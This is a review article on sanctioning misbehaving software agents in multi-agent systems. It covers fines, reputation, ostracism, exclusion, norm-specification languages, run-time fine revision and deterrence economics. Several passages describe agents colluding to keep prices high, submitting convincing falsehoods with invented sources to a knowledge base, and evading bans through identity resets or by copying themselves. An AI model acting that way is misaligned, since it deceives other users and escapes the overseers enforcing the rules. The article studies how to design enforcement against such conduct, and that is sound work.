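# Sanctions for misbehaving agents in multi-agent systems: fines, ostracism and exclusion

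## What counts as a sanction among software agents

In a multi-agent system, several programs act in a shared environment, where they trade, divide up resources or post messages. A sanction is a penalty or restriction imposed because a program broke the rules of that environment. It can apply to the program or to the person or firm behind it. The usual forms are fines, refusals to deal and bans. Computer scientists have written about sanctions since the early 1990s, using terms that come mostly from law and sociology. The subject has become more practical as programs built on language models start to buy and sell services by themselves.

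In a marketplace where programs hire one another, one program might pay another to translate a forty-page contract and receive a text with a third of the clauses missing. The firm that runs the marketplace could fine the seller, suspend it for a month, or tell the other programs to avoid it. These responses differ in who bears the burden, whether the buyer gets anything back, and how easily the people behind the seller can evade them.

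The seller in this example is an agent, a program that chooses its own actions in an environment it shares with others. Its owner is the person or firm that controls it and receives its gains. A norm is a rule of conduct that an agent can break, here the rule that a seller delivers everything the buyer has paid for. The enforcer detects violations and imposes penalties, and it need not be the marketplace. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes institutional enforcement by a single authority, social enforcement by some of the agents, and self-enforcement, where an agent applies the norm to itself. An enforcer may also be subject to a norm. In the paper's short example program, an agent called alice misses a three-second deadline and incurs a fine. Another agent, bob, then has two seconds to apply the fine, and the penalty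 for failing to do so is removal from the system.

*Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) defines a sanction as a reaction to the violation of a norm, or to compliance with it, whose main aim is to promote compliance. If a translation agent stores its own sloppy output and its next job goes badly as a result, the loss is not a sanction, because nobody imposed it to promote compliance. The definition also includes rewards, but most of the computing literature uses the word only for penalties, which is the relevant sense for fines and bans.

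### Penalising a violation or making it impossible

An institution can also make its norms impossible for agents to break, which computer scientists call regimentation. In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2007) contrast it with enforcement, which leaves violations possible and reacts to them. Online shops, for instance, regiment payment by withholding the goods until the customer agrees to the card charge.

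Their main illustration is chess. An electronic board that accepts only legal moves regiments the rules, so nobody can move a rook like a bishop. If the board instead accepts any move and an automatic referee catches every illegal one, players can break the rules on purpose, perhaps to distract the opponent, and will do so whenever the advantage seems worth the penalty. A human referee misses some violations, so those go unpunished, and a player who could cheat but doesn't may earn the opponent's trust. The rules of chess are the same in all three versions, but the players' options and their reasons for using them differ.

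Regimentation guarantees compliance, but Grossi and colleagues give two reasons for not always using it. Making violations impossible can make ordinary business intolerably slow. A postal service could prevent damaged deliveries by having the courier wait while each addressee opens the parcel and confirms its condition, but then every addressee would have to be at home. Violations can also be useful, because other agents can learn from a record of who breaks the rules and who keeps them, and no such record can exist where breaking them is impossible.

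The marketplace faces the same choice. It could hold the buyer's money until somebody has checked the translation. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in ERC-8183, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain. The client deposits the fee, the provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether the fee goes to the provider or back to the client. This stops a seller from collecting on work that the evaluator rejects, but it does not prevent bad work or careless evaluation, and it adds a third party to every sale. A program cannot simply determine quality from the file, so a norm about quality seems hard to enforce without some penalties after the event.

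### Kinds of sanction

A fine takes money, credit or another transferable resource. Grossi and colleagues point out that it restricts an agent only if the agent has a limited budget and a lot to buy with it. The enforcer also needs a way to collect. It can make agents entering the system sign a contract that lets it pay fines from their funds, or it can demand a deposit. In blockchain systems, such a deposit is usually called a stake, and seizing it is called slashing.

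When an agent learns from a numerical reward, its designers can subtract from that reward instead. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) suggests penalising agents that jointly keep prices high for the recent steps that led to the collusive outcome as well as for the latest action. For agents built on language models, it proposes rejecting the offending output and forcing a new attempt under stricter constraints, or lowering the agent's score. A penalty on the training reward takes no money from the agent's owner, so it can only work by changing what the agent does next. A marketplace cannot normally apply such a penalty to an agent that somebody else has trained.

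An outside enforcer can more easily restrict an agent's capabilities. Idowu and colleagues list such measures as closing its communication channels, cutting its access to shared memory, shortening its planning horizon and withdrawing its right to call particular tools. The translation seller might keep its account but no longer be able to message buyers directly.

A lowered reputation acts through third parties, and Nardin and colleagues call it an indirect sanction. For example, agent A tells agent B that agent C is unreliable, and C later loses work when B hires another agent. C may never find out why, and if it doesn't notice the penalty, it will have trouble connecting it with what it did and may not change its behaviour. A lowered reputation also has no effect in a system where no agent consults reputations.

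Ostracism is the refusal of other agents to deal with a violator, without a central order. If the marketplace publishes a warning about the translation seller and leaves buyers free to ignore it, any refusals are ostracism, even though the information came from the centre. If the marketplace blocks the sales itself, it has excluded the seller. Some recent proposals fall near the line between the two. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes one in which agents that kept serving a sanctioned agent would risk sanctions themselves, which makes the refusal much less voluntary. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a milder scheme in which, once someone has verified a breach, each counterparty narrows its dealings with the offender in proportion to the breach and restores them after a remedy. The scheme is modelled on a band of hunters in which any member, however low in standing,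 could apply the sanction in ordinary dealings.

Exclusion is removal from a system, or from some of its benefits, by an enforcer. Idowu and colleagues divide it into three grades:

- Soft exclusion leaves the agent running but keeps it away from valuable business, for example by limiting its counterparties or placing it in a probationary pool under closer scrutiny.
- Hard exclusion removes the agent for a fixed time or a fixed number of interactions.
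- Permanent debarment shuts out repeat or severe violators for good.

The translation seller would be limited to small jobs, suspended for a month, or banned for life. The human precedent is debarment from public contracts, which often lasts for a fixed term. The World Bank, for example, debarred the construction firm Colas Madagascar for two years over collusive and fraudulent practices in an airports project.

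An enforcer can also combine these penalties into graduated sanctions, which become more severe with each repeat violation. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) specifies a ladder from warnings to bans for agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base. The accompanying simulation of 100 agents never used the ladder, so the design is untested.

### What a sanction can achieve

Most people think of sanctions as a deterrent. The suspended seller's owner adds a check for missing clauses to avoid losing another month's income, and other owners who hear of the suspension may do the same. Following the legal literature, Nardin and colleagues call the effect on the offender individual deterrence and the effect on onlookers general deterrence. For either to work, the expected penalty must exceed the gain from the violation.

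Incapacitation prevents the offender from repeating the violation while the sanction lasts. The seller, for example, cannot deliver bad translations during its month of suspension because it cannot deliver any. Incapacitation resembles regimentation, but Nardin and colleagues distinguish the two by duration, since regimentation makes a violation permanently impossible.

Compensation pays the victim of a violation. If a seller's fine goes to the marketplace instead, the buyer still has a defective contract and has lost money. Grossi and colleagues describe the marketplace as a mediator when the fine goes to the buyer, and the payment keeps its deterrent effect. They suggest compensation where a violation harms other agents and see no need for it where only the institution is harmed.

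A sanction can also warn the owner that something is wrong with the agent. The missing clauses may come from a fault the owner has not noticed, such as a limit on the length of text the program can handle. Grossi and colleagues remark that, for simple agents, a penalty that blocks the agent's goal is less a punishment than an incentive for the developer to redesign the agent. Johnson also treats sanctions as a signal that operators need to intervene, and provides a separate procedure for agents that are broken rather than hostile.

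Sanctions deter only agents that respond to penalties, and software agents may not. A simple reactive program treats a ban like any other fact about its surroundings. A more capable agent may find another route to its goal, and one that understands norms may have already accounted for the fine when it decided to break the rule. Grossi and colleagues conclude that no one can know how a given sanction will affect every agent in an institution open to agents from many developers. They also conclude that probation, which works on people partly as a moral warning, makes no sense for most agents.

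An agent built on a language model may respond to disapproval from other agents because the model learned from human text, although according to *Law at the Speed of AI* it is unknown whether such signals change later conduct. But many agents keep no memory between sessions. Johnson observes that an agent penalised in one round may be unaware of the penalty in the next, and infers that sanctions must be access controls that the system itself applies. On that view, sanctions contain harm without teaching the agent anything.

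A sanction can work by getting a response from the agent's owner, who remembers a suspension and the month's revenue it lost them. Lawyers disagree about whether an AI agent can be punished at all, but a fine taken from the owner's account does not depend on the answer. Incapacitation works even if neither the program nor the owner responds, because a suspended account cannot sell.

Even so, exclusion does not work against every offence. Blackledge, Papaoikonomou and colleagues consider groups that can survive only if every member takes part in some common effort. If an agent's offence is staying away, excluding it has the same result as the offence. By contrast, a suspension penalises the translation seller because it prevents sales that the seller, or its owner, wants to make.

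### The identity problem

A penalty attached to an agent lasts only as long as the agent's identity, and software identities are easy to discard. The owner of the suspended seller can simply open a new account, which is called an identity reset or whitewashing. Gatta and colleagues see a clear opportunity for this in ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 that gives agents on Ethereum public registries of identity and reputation but lets anyone create a new identity without permission. The owner can also copy or alter the agent. Idowu and colleagues imagine a developer who responds to a sanction on "Model A" by deploying "Model A.1", whose parameters differ by one per cent, and they call the point at which an altered agent becomes a new one an open question. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes an agent that makes seventeen copies of itself, so that an enforcer must decide how many of the eighteen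 to suspend. An agent can also be sold with its account and record, so that the penalty falls on a buyer who did nothing wrong, or a good record passes to someone who means to exploit it. Non-transferable identities, an idea taken up in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, would address the problem of sales. Probation for any new agent of a sanctioned operator would address identity resets, provided that someone can connect the new agent with the operator. Where nobody can, the enforcer may impose a newcomer penalty, meaning worse terms for every new identity, honest or not, or require a stake that each agent pays before its first sale. Otherwise the sanction neither deters nor incapacitates, because the operator can carry on under a new identity.

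Researchers have studied whether sanctions work in several ways, which produce different kinds of evidence. Design studies show that an enforcer can specify a sanction precisely enough for a program to carry it out, but they cannot show whether any agent then behaves better. Economic models calculate how large a penalty must be to deter owners who reason as the model assumes. In simulations with programmed agents, researchers can freely vary the length of a ban, but the programmer has already decided how the agents react to it. Experiments with learning agents and language-model agents do not fix the reaction in advance, but they usually use small, artificial settings. Running systems involve real money and real owners, but seldom a comparison group. Legal analysis addresses who has to pay when the owner has since copied, altered or sold the agent that broke the rule, a question that no experiment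 can settle.

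## Design studies: how sanctions are specified and carried out

Before the marketplace can suspend the translation seller, someone has to write the rule for suspension in a form that a program can execute. The rule must specify who owes what to whom and by when, how to recognise a failure, and what to do about it. Fornara and Colombetti (2008), in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, developed a way to write such rules for open systems, whose designers do not know in advance which agents will join. Their norms therefore refer to roles, such as seller or auctioneer, and the software fills in the agents' names later.

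### Active and passive sanctions

Fornara and Colombetti divide sanctions by who acts. An active sanction is an action that the violator must perform, such as paying a fine. A passive sanction is one that the enforcer may apply to the violator, such as lowering its reputation, withdrawing its authorisation to do certain things, changing its role or expelling it. To implement an active sanction, the software must specify an action and a deadline, then check whether the violator performed the action in time. For a passive sanction, it must give the enforcer a power that the enforcer lacks at other times.

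Fornara and Colombetti authorise particular agents to punish violators but do not require them to do so, whereas some earlier models obliged them to act. If the interaction cannot continue until someone has dealt with the violation, the designer can add a separate norm that obliges the enforcer to use its power.

### The life of a commitment

A norm has no effect until an event activates it. Each time this happens, the system creates a separate commitment for each agent in the relevant role, so it can tell one violation from another. The commitment records the debtor who must act, the creditor who is owed the action, the action and its time limit, and the sanctions for failure.

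The commitment is pending at first. It becomes fulfilled if the debtor acts in time and violated if the deadline passes, unless the creditor has cancelled it. After a violation, the commitment becomes extinguished if the debtor performs the active sanction in time, and irrecoverable otherwise. Passive sanctions do not affect these states, because the debtor is not responsible for whether somebody else carries them out.

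The worked example is a Dutch auction, in which the auctioneer starts with a high price and lowers it until somebody accepts. Fornara and Colombetti leave the times and amounts open, so the figures here are illustrative. A norm requires the auctioneer to cut the price by €5 whenever ten seconds pass without a taker, and to announce the cut within two seconds. At noon the auctioneer asks €100 for a crate of tulips. Ten seconds later nobody has accepted, so the norm comes into force and the auctioneer has a pending commitment to announce €95 by 12:00:12. If it does, the commitment is fulfilled.

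If the auctioneer stays silent, the commitment becomes violated. An automatic rule then authorises the system to announce a price itself and to lower the auctioneer's public reputation. The auctioneer also has a limited time, say a minute, to pay the system a fine equal to the asking price. Payment extinguishes the violation, although the auctioneer's reputation may already have fallen. If the auctioneer doesn't pay in time, the commitment becomes irrecoverable. Another rule withdraws each power once the system has used it, so the system cannot lower the auctioneer's reputation twice for one missed announcement.

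The power to announce a price is mainly for repairing the damage. The bidders want the auction to continue, and it can once the system announces €95, whatever happens to the auctioneer afterwards.

### Unpaid fines

An auctioneer that ignored its duty to lower the price can also ignore the fine, and an "irrecoverable" entry in a database does not force it to pay. A fine that depends on voluntary payment therefore needs another sanction to support it, which in the auction is the loss of reputation.

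That only moves the problem if the second sanction depends on another autonomous agent, which may also fail to act. The designer can oblige that agent to punish and attach a sanction to its failure, but then someone has to apply that sanction too. Fornara and Colombetti let the designer decide where the chain stops, and accept that some violations will go unpunished. When a violation must be punished, they assign the sanction to the system itself, modelled as a special agent that can only follow instructions fixed before the interaction starts. Punishment is then certain unless the software fails.

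This works for penalties that the system can impose alone, such as lowering a score or closing an account, but the system cannot take money that the auctioneer keeps elsewhere. If it held a stake from the auctioneer, it could deduct the fine itself, which would make the fine a passive sanction instead of an active one. Expulsion is just as easy to automate, but the model has no way to detect whether a new auctioneer is the one the system just expelled.

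### From detection to review

The auction rules cover one violation and its immediate consequences. Nardin and colleagues describe a longer process that includes choosing a sanction and checking whether it worked. Their typology helps an enforcer choose by classifying sanctions along dimensions such as polarity (penalty or reward), directness and purpose. For example, an enforcer that wants to stop bad translations tonight needs incapacitation rather than a warning.

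As Yan and colleagues summarise the process, it uses two stores of information. One, called De Jure, holds the norms and the available sanctions. The other, De Facto, holds the history of past sanctions and their results. Five components use these stores, and in the translation marketplace they would work roughly as follows:

- The Detector notices an action that some norm regulates, here the delivery of a translated contract.
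- The Evaluator looks up the norm, finds that a third of the clauses are missing, checks what happened after earlier violations, and chooses a sanction or decides against one.
- The Executor applies the sanction, for instance by suspending the seller for a month.
- The Controller watches the seller's deliveries after it returns and records whether they have improved.
- The Legislator compares the results with the rules and changes the rules if necessary, perhaps by replacing the suspension with a fine.

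The same program can contain all five components, or different agents can take them on.

The later stages depend on detection, and the designs mostly assume that it works. To check that an agent has not done something forbidden, Fornara and Colombetti have to assume that anything the system has not recorded did not happen. A seller forbidden to pass confidential contracts to subcontractors would therefore count as compliant if it passed them on outside the marketplace. Other violations leave a record that looks normal. Johnson points out that an agent can follow every procedure while submitting a convincing falsehood, with invented sources, to a shared knowledge base. A detector that checks only conduct will find nothing wrong. The missing clauses are easier to detect, but a program or person still has to compare the two texts.

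### Agents that decide whether to sanction

If no central authority applies sanctions, each agent needs its own way to judge violations. Yan and colleagues developed NPL(s), a programming language for norms, for such agents. In several earlier languages, a sanction was just another obligation or a fixed part of a norm. NPL(s) makes it a separate rule with its own condition, so an agent can take the circumstances into account.

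In the example of alice and bob, alice is fined for missing a deadline only if alice is not in an emergency. In an emergency, alice has still violated the norm but owes nothing. The size of the fine also depends on the facts. In the story that accompanies the program, the initial fine is 20 and a surcharge multiplies it by ten, so bob has to fine alice 200.

The language's interpreter only produces a statement that alice should pay a fine. An agent such as bob has to act on that statement, or the environment does, much as a camera system issues fines to drivers who cross a red light. The removal of bob is also only a statement, which Yan and colleagues assume the environment can carry out, so here too the last enforcer is software that has no choice about enforcing.

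A decision can come between stating a sanction and carrying it out. Each agent has its own norms and its own record of past sanctions, and its programmer writes its reactions as ordinary plans, so two agents with the same norm can react differently to the same violation. An agent that only carries out sanctions does not need to be able to choose them.

Yan and colleagues illustrated this with a laboratory plant that fills bottles with liquids such as yoghurt and milk. A valve agent estimates the liquid's flow rate, a unit agent runs the filling station, and a plant agent distributes orders among the stations. When the valve agent's record falls below a threshold, the unit agent tells it to adjust its estimate. After three bad fills in a row, the unit agent orders the valve to clean itself, because residue may have clogged it. After five bad fills in a row, the plant agent can stop sending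 orders to the station and ask a human to repair it.

Cleaning a valve counts as a sanction here, though it hardly sounds like a punishment. It suits the likely cause, a clog, which a fine would not clear.

The example shows that the language can express such rules and that agents can process them. Yan and colleagues did not measure whether the plant filled more bottles correctly, and they left trials on the real plant to later work. They also assumed that an agent always applies the sanction it chooses. They omitted the Controller and the Legislator, so the agents in the plant can choose a sanction but cannot revise the rules if it fails.

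### Revising sanctions at run time

In *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell’Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz automated the revision of sanctions. In their example, a city enforces a speed limit and a minimum distance between cars on a ring road. The city wants short trips and few halted cars but cannot know beforehand which fines will achieve this, so a supervising program monitors the traffic and changes the fines when the system misses its targets.

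The supervisor looks for fines under which the whole system performs well, even if some cars still speed. It does not raise fines until every car complies, because universal compliance can make the traffic worse. It uses a Bayesian network, which is a set of linked probability tables, to estimate from observed traffic how often the system meets its targets when cars keep or break each norm. It also uses an estimate of how much each type of driver would pay to break a norm.

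In the simulation, rich and brave drivers accept a fine of up to 2 units for each violation, and brave middle-class drivers accept up to 1. Poor and cautious drivers pay nothing. Dell’Anna and colleagues use these limits to calculate the largest share of cars that could have a reason to break a norm, here with the fine for the other norm at the same level:

| Fine | Even mix of four types | 75% cautious | 75% rich and brave |
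|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 84% |
| 2 | 25% | 9% | 75% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When most drivers are rich and brave, doubling the fine from 1 to 2 makes little difference, but raising it to 3 removes every reason to violate. The share of drivers with a reason to violate is an upper limit on the share who actually do, because a driver willing to pay the fine for speeding may be stuck behind a slow car.

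The supervisor then has to work out how much behaviour must change. For a single norm, one of its strategies uses the inequality

P(targets met) + [P(targets met | norm broken) − P(targets met | norm kept)] × Δ ≥ desired level,

where Δ is the change in the probability that cars break the norm. Suppose the system meets its targets 90 per cent of the time when cars keep the speed limit and 50 per cent when they break it, and that they break it half the time. It then meets them 70 per cent of the time overall. To reach 90 per cent, Δ has to be −0.5, so speeding must stop altogether. In the even mix of drivers, only a fine of 3 guarantees that.

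This strategy treats each norm as if the others stayed the same, although the supervisor may change several fines at once. A more elaborate version solves for all the norms together. Two simpler strategies determine only whether cars should break a norm more or less often, either norm by norm or by finding the best combination. The remaining two also consider which norms cars usually break when the system misses its targets, and one of them uses the overall level of compliance to decide which norms to revise. Under every strategy, the supervisor looks for an untried set of fines close to the current one that should move behaviour in the right direction.

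Dell'Anna and colleagues tested all six in a traffic simulator under two conditions, one with 40 cars and an obstacle and the other with 80 cars and no obstacle. Each of two norms could carry any of four fines in each condition, which gave 256 combinations. Twelve experiments varied the mix of drivers and the strictness of the norms, and the supervisor started from every combination in turn.

In the hardest experiment, only 3 of the 256 combinations met the target. The strategy that solves for all norms together needed about 12 revisions on average to find one, the strategy that treats each norm separately needed 52, and trying new combinations at random would take about 63. In the easiest experiment, 96 combinations met the target, and the six strategies averaged between 1.1 and 1.4 revisions, while a random search would need fewer than two. Solving for all norms together therefore helps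 mainly where good combinations are rare, although in one experiment with 6 good combinations it took more than twice as many revisions as the simplest strategy.

These results depend on generous assumptions. The supervisor detects every violation and knows the drivers' preferences accurately, and those preferences never change. A car pays at most one fine per lap for breaking a given norm, so the fine in effect buys permission to speed for the rest of the lap. The cars respond to fines because the programmers gave them budgets for fines. The simulation is good evidence that a supervisor can find suitable penalties for such drivers, but it does not show whether real agents resemble them.

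### An escalation ladder for agents without memory

Johnson designed the Deliberative Curation ladder of sanctions for agents that may not remember a penalty, so deterrence alone cannot govern them. It applies to agents that propose, review and dispute entries in the knowledge base. The ladder starts with a warning. Further violations bring a limit on how often the agent may act, then the suspension of some of its privileges, and eventually a ban. Collusion and abuse of the system move an agent up the ladder faster than poor content does. The software counts violations within a time window, 50 rounds in the simulation, so that occasional errors do not add up to a serious penalty.

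Agents and their owners can look up their current status and the rules under the protocol, and ignorance of either is no defence. The higher steps work even if nobody checks, because a rate limit slows an agent that can produce entries with almost no effort, and a suspension keeps it from doing further damage. Johnson expects the ladder to deter agents that have a memory and owners who pay attention, though it only contains the harm from the rest.

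At the higher steps the protocol also notifies the owner, who can pause the agent, repair it and restart it. This works only if the owner reads the message and cares about the agent's access.

An agent that submits duplicates or votes at random because of a software fault goes into quarantine instead of facing the ordinary sanctions. During quarantine, its votes count for less and its contributions go into a low-priority queue. Quarantine does not move the agent up the ladder of sanctions, so it can return to full participation once repaired. If it is still broken when the quarantine's time limit expires, it faces the ordinary sanctions.

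The protocol distinguishes broken agents from hostile ones by the pattern of their errors. Random errors suggest a fault, while errors that consistently favour bad entries over good ones suggest manipulation. The owner can also start the quarantine by reporting a fault. Both routes seem open to abuse, since a hostile agent could add random errors to its record or its owner could claim a fault to gain time. The time limit restricts what they can gain, but Johnson did not test the classification separately.

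The protocol counters identity resets with a newcomer penalty. New identities have the minimum voting weight, cannot review or dispute entries, and submit their work to a queue with closer scrutiny. This limits what one new identity can do, but Johnson acknowledges that an owner can cheaply create thousands of them, whose combined votes could outweigh those of trusted agents. He suggests charging owners for registration and limiting how fast they can create identities.

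Johnson ran each of two scenarios 30 times for 500 rounds, and the simulation never used the ladder. Removing the sanctions left every reported result unchanged. Either the reputation system had already reduced the influence of bad agents, or the thresholds were too lenient. The results still include a rate of wrongful sanctions, 3.3 per cent in one scenario and 6.8 per cent in the other, but these rates probably do not count penalties that the system imposed, because they are the same in the runs with sanctions switched off.

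An untested ladder of sanctions is still a usable specification, and so are the auction rules. The marketplace could adapt the auction rules by replacing the lower price with a complete translation and the loss of reputation with a month's suspension. Its software could then detect a late or rejected delivery, suspend the seller and restore the account on the right day. The specification does not determine whether the seller's next translation would be complete, which depends partly on whether the seller would lose more from a month without sales than from opening a new account.

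## Economic models: how large a penalty must be when an agent can start again

Economists assume that the translation seller's owner compares what a violation would earn with what it would probably cost, and breaks the rule whenever the earnings are larger. The required penalty can be calculated from this assumption, but the calculation cannot show whether real owners or agents behave this way.

### The deterrence condition

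The basic condition goes back to the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A violation brings the owner a gain g. The enforcer detects it with probability q, and detection costs the owner a loss L. An owner who cares only about average results will keep the rule if

q × L > g.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the seller saves 60 by leaving out a third of a contract and the marketplace catches half of such cases. To deter this, a fine must exceed 120. If the marketplace caught only a quarter, the fine would have to exceed 240. Raising a fine usually costs an enforcer less than catching more violations, so heavy fines with little monitoring can look like the cheaper option.

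Fines look worse once the enforcer makes mistakes. Suppose the marketplace also fines honest sellers on 5 per cent of jobs. Because honesty no longer avoids the fine entirely, the condition becomes (q − w) × L > g, where w is the rate of wrongful fines. The fine has to rise to just over 133, and an honest seller pays an average of almost 7 per job in wrongful fines.

Exclusion takes future income instead of money in hand. Most owners value income less the later it arrives. Economists represent this with a discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1 by which the owner multiplies an amount for each round of waiting. If the seller earns h a round and the marketplace excludes it for T rounds, the loss, valued at the moment exclusion starts, is

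h + hd + hd² + … + hd^(T−1) = h(1 − d^T)/(1 − d).

With an income of 10 a round and a discount factor of 0.95, even a permanent ban costs the owner only 200, because distant rounds count for so little. The loss first passes 120 when exclusion lasts 18 rounds. The required length depends heavily on the chance of detection and on the owner's patience:

| Chance of detection | Loss must exceed | d = 0.99 | d = 0.95 | d = 0.90 |
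|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80 | 9 rounds | 10 rounds | 16 rounds |
| 50% | 120 | 13 rounds | 18 rounds | no length deters |
| 25% | 240 | 28 rounds | no length deters | no length deters |

An owner with a discount factor of 0.90 values its whole future in the marketplace at 100, so even a lifetime ban cannot impose the required loss of 120. Slow detection also weakens every penalty, because owners discount later losses. If the buyer notices the missing clauses five rounds after paying, the required loss for an owner with a discount factor of 0.95 rises from 120 to about 155.

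### When a fresh identity is cheap

If the owner can open a new account for 30 and earn full income from it at once, a ban never costs it more than 30, because it can open a new account whenever waiting would cost more. When the marketplace catches half of all violations, the average loss is at most 15, compared with a gain of 60. No length of exclusion deters this owner, and a permanent ban works no better than a ban of four rounds.

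The marketplace can respond with a newcomer penalty, for example by making every new account work for 12 rounds without pay. Starting again then costs about 92 in lost income plus 30 for the account, or 122 in total, which is just enough. The ban must still last 18 rounds, because the owner would wait out a shorter one.

Every honest entrant also loses the 92, out of a future in the marketplace worth 200. An honest seller that expects to leave before its nineteenth round will not recover the 30 it paid for the account. The marketplace must also keep newcomers away from jobs on which they could gain 60 by cheating, because the owner of an account in its first unpaid round has almost nothing to lose. The owner can replace the account for 30 and start the same probation again.

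The figure of 92 assumes that an owner runs one account at a time. An owner of software can put a spare account through probation while the main account keeps earning, so the spare is ready when the marketplace bans the main one. The spare costs 30 plus some unpaid work, which a program may be able to do for very little. Probation is therefore a much weaker penalty against such an owner than calculated, but an entry fee keeps its effect because the owner has to pay it for each account.

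A stake above 120 also deters the seller, and the owner cannot escape it by opening a new account, because the marketplace already holds the money. If a ban also forces the owner to buy a new account for 30, a stake above 90 is enough. An honest seller gets its stake back when it leaves but cannot use the money in the meantime. If the owner's discount factor of 0.95 reflects what money could earn elsewhere, tying up 120 costs the owner 6 a round, more than half its income of 10. If the money could earn only 1 per cent a round elsewhere, the cost is 1.20.

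### Fines larger than the agent can pay

A fine of 121 satisfies the condition only if the marketplace can collect it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that might cause accidents costing more than they own. Raising a penalty above what someone owns has no further effect, because no one can collect the excess. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

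If the translation seller's account holds 50, the marketplace can collect only 50 of the 121 fine. At a 50 per cent chance of detection, the owner expects to lose 25 and gain 60. Better monitoring alone would not deter the owner, because even a certain loss of 50 is smaller than the gain. If the marketplace can also seize the 60 that the seller saved, the expected loss rises to 55, which is still less than 60. Owners can deliberately keep the balance low by moving an agent's earnings elsewhere each evening.

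In Shavell's model, parties with very few assets choose to take no care, and those with more assets take more. They behave better under a negligence rule than under strict liability. A negligence rule makes them pay only if they took less than the required care, so taking that care removes the liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. A marketplace could copy this by fining a seller for missing clauses only if the seller skipped a required completeness check. A smaller balance would then secure compliance, though the marketplace would need to verify that the seller had run the check.

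The enforcer can also refuse entry to anyone who could not pay. Shavell (2005) analysed this remedy, which closely resembles a stake, in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. An asset requirement keeps out the parties with the least reason to be careful, but it also keeps out some poor parties whose activity would do more good than harm. Shavell proves that the best requirement is always lower than the full harm a party could cause, because parties whose assets fall just short of that harm already have nearly the right incentives. Admitting them does almost no damage, and some of them bring benefits.

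Compulsory insurance lets poorer parties take part, but its effect depends on what the insurer can observe. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but without insurance the person expects to pay only $1,000. With $500,000 of cover, the premium alone is $5,000. If the insurer can observe precautions and adjust the premium for them, the person has a good reason to take them. Otherwise, insurance removes part of the reason to be careful, and a plain asset requirement may work better. To set premiums this way for translation agents, an insurer would have to know how each one checks its output.

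### Why newcomers meet distrust

In the example, the marketplace imposed the 12 unpaid rounds. Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that a newcomer penalty can also arise as a convention among the participants, without a central authority.

In the 1999 version of the paper, Friedman and Resnick model a large population whose members are paired at random in each round. Each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player always earns more by cheating, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheaters earn 0 each. If only one player cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the cooperator gets −1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives, so a player stays for 1/α rounds on average. Everyone can look up the complete record of any identifier, but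 players can take a new identifier for free, and nobody can tell a player who has done so from a real newcomer.

If identifiers are fixed, the players can sustain full cooperation with a mild form of ostracism. They cooperate with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so cheating is worthwhile only if the player is likely to leave first.

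When identifiers are free, a player who cheats returns as a newcomer, and everyone cooperates with newcomers. The players could instead agree to stop cooperating permanently as soon as anybody cheats. A new identifier would then be useless, and in theory nobody would cheat. But one malicious player, or one person who pressed the wrong key, would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick therefore give every action a small probability of error and ask how much cooperation a large population can still sustain.

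They propose a convention called paying your dues. Veterans with clean records cooperate with one another. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran sometimes cheats. A player who cheats and then changes identifier becomes a newcomer again, and veterans cheat newcomers just often enough to make this unprofitable. If a tenth of the population leaves each round, veterans must cheat newcomers about 58 per cent of the time. The convention is an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by departing from it alone.

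In this equilibrium, nobody cheats on purpose and comes back under a new name, so nearly all the newcomers who pay dues are genuine. They have to pay because veterans would otherwise be tempted to cheat and return as newcomers. Friedman and Resnick found milder versions of these dues online. Veterans trading cards for the game Magic expected a newcomer to send its card first, and sellers on eBay might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before posting the goods.

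The average payoff per round falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α). If players stay for ten rounds on average, the population loses about 5 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation, and if they stay for five, about 11 per cent. The loss from distrust therefore grows with turnover, which matters for software because owners may create an agent for one project and then delete it.

Friedman and Resnick also prove that no other equilibrium does substantially better in a large population with occasional errors, as long as fewer than 30 per cent of players leave each round. Veterans stay honest only if their average expected payoff exceeds that of newcomers by enough to make cheating and re-entering unprofitable. The least wasteful way to create this gap is for veterans to cheat newcomers, because part of what the newcomer loses goes to the veteran. Starting newcomers on small transactions wastes more,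 because the newcomer's loss benefits nobody. In the translation marketplace, the 12 unpaid rounds are therefore less wasteful if buyers receive free translations than if new sellers sit idle.

An entry fee wastes even less, since it only moves money. Unlike a forfeitable bond, it also needs no authority to decide who has cheated. But a fee large enough to deter a rich player from cheating may exceed what a poor player expects to earn. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which a tenth of the players leave each round and rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. With the payoffs above, a rich player will prefer to cheat and pay for a new identifier unless the fee exceeds about 111. A poor player expects to earn about 10 from its entire stay, so it will not enter at that fee.

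### Identifiers that cannot be replaced

Friedman and Resnick prefer a remedy in which a trusted intermediary issues each person only one identifier for a given arena, such as an auction site. Ordinary identifiers remain available, but players cheat anyone who uses one, so in equilibrium everybody chooses the identifier they cannot replace. Newcomers no longer have to accept being cheated at first, and cooperation returns to the level possible with fixed identities. The scheme does not rely on a fee, so it does not exclude poor players.

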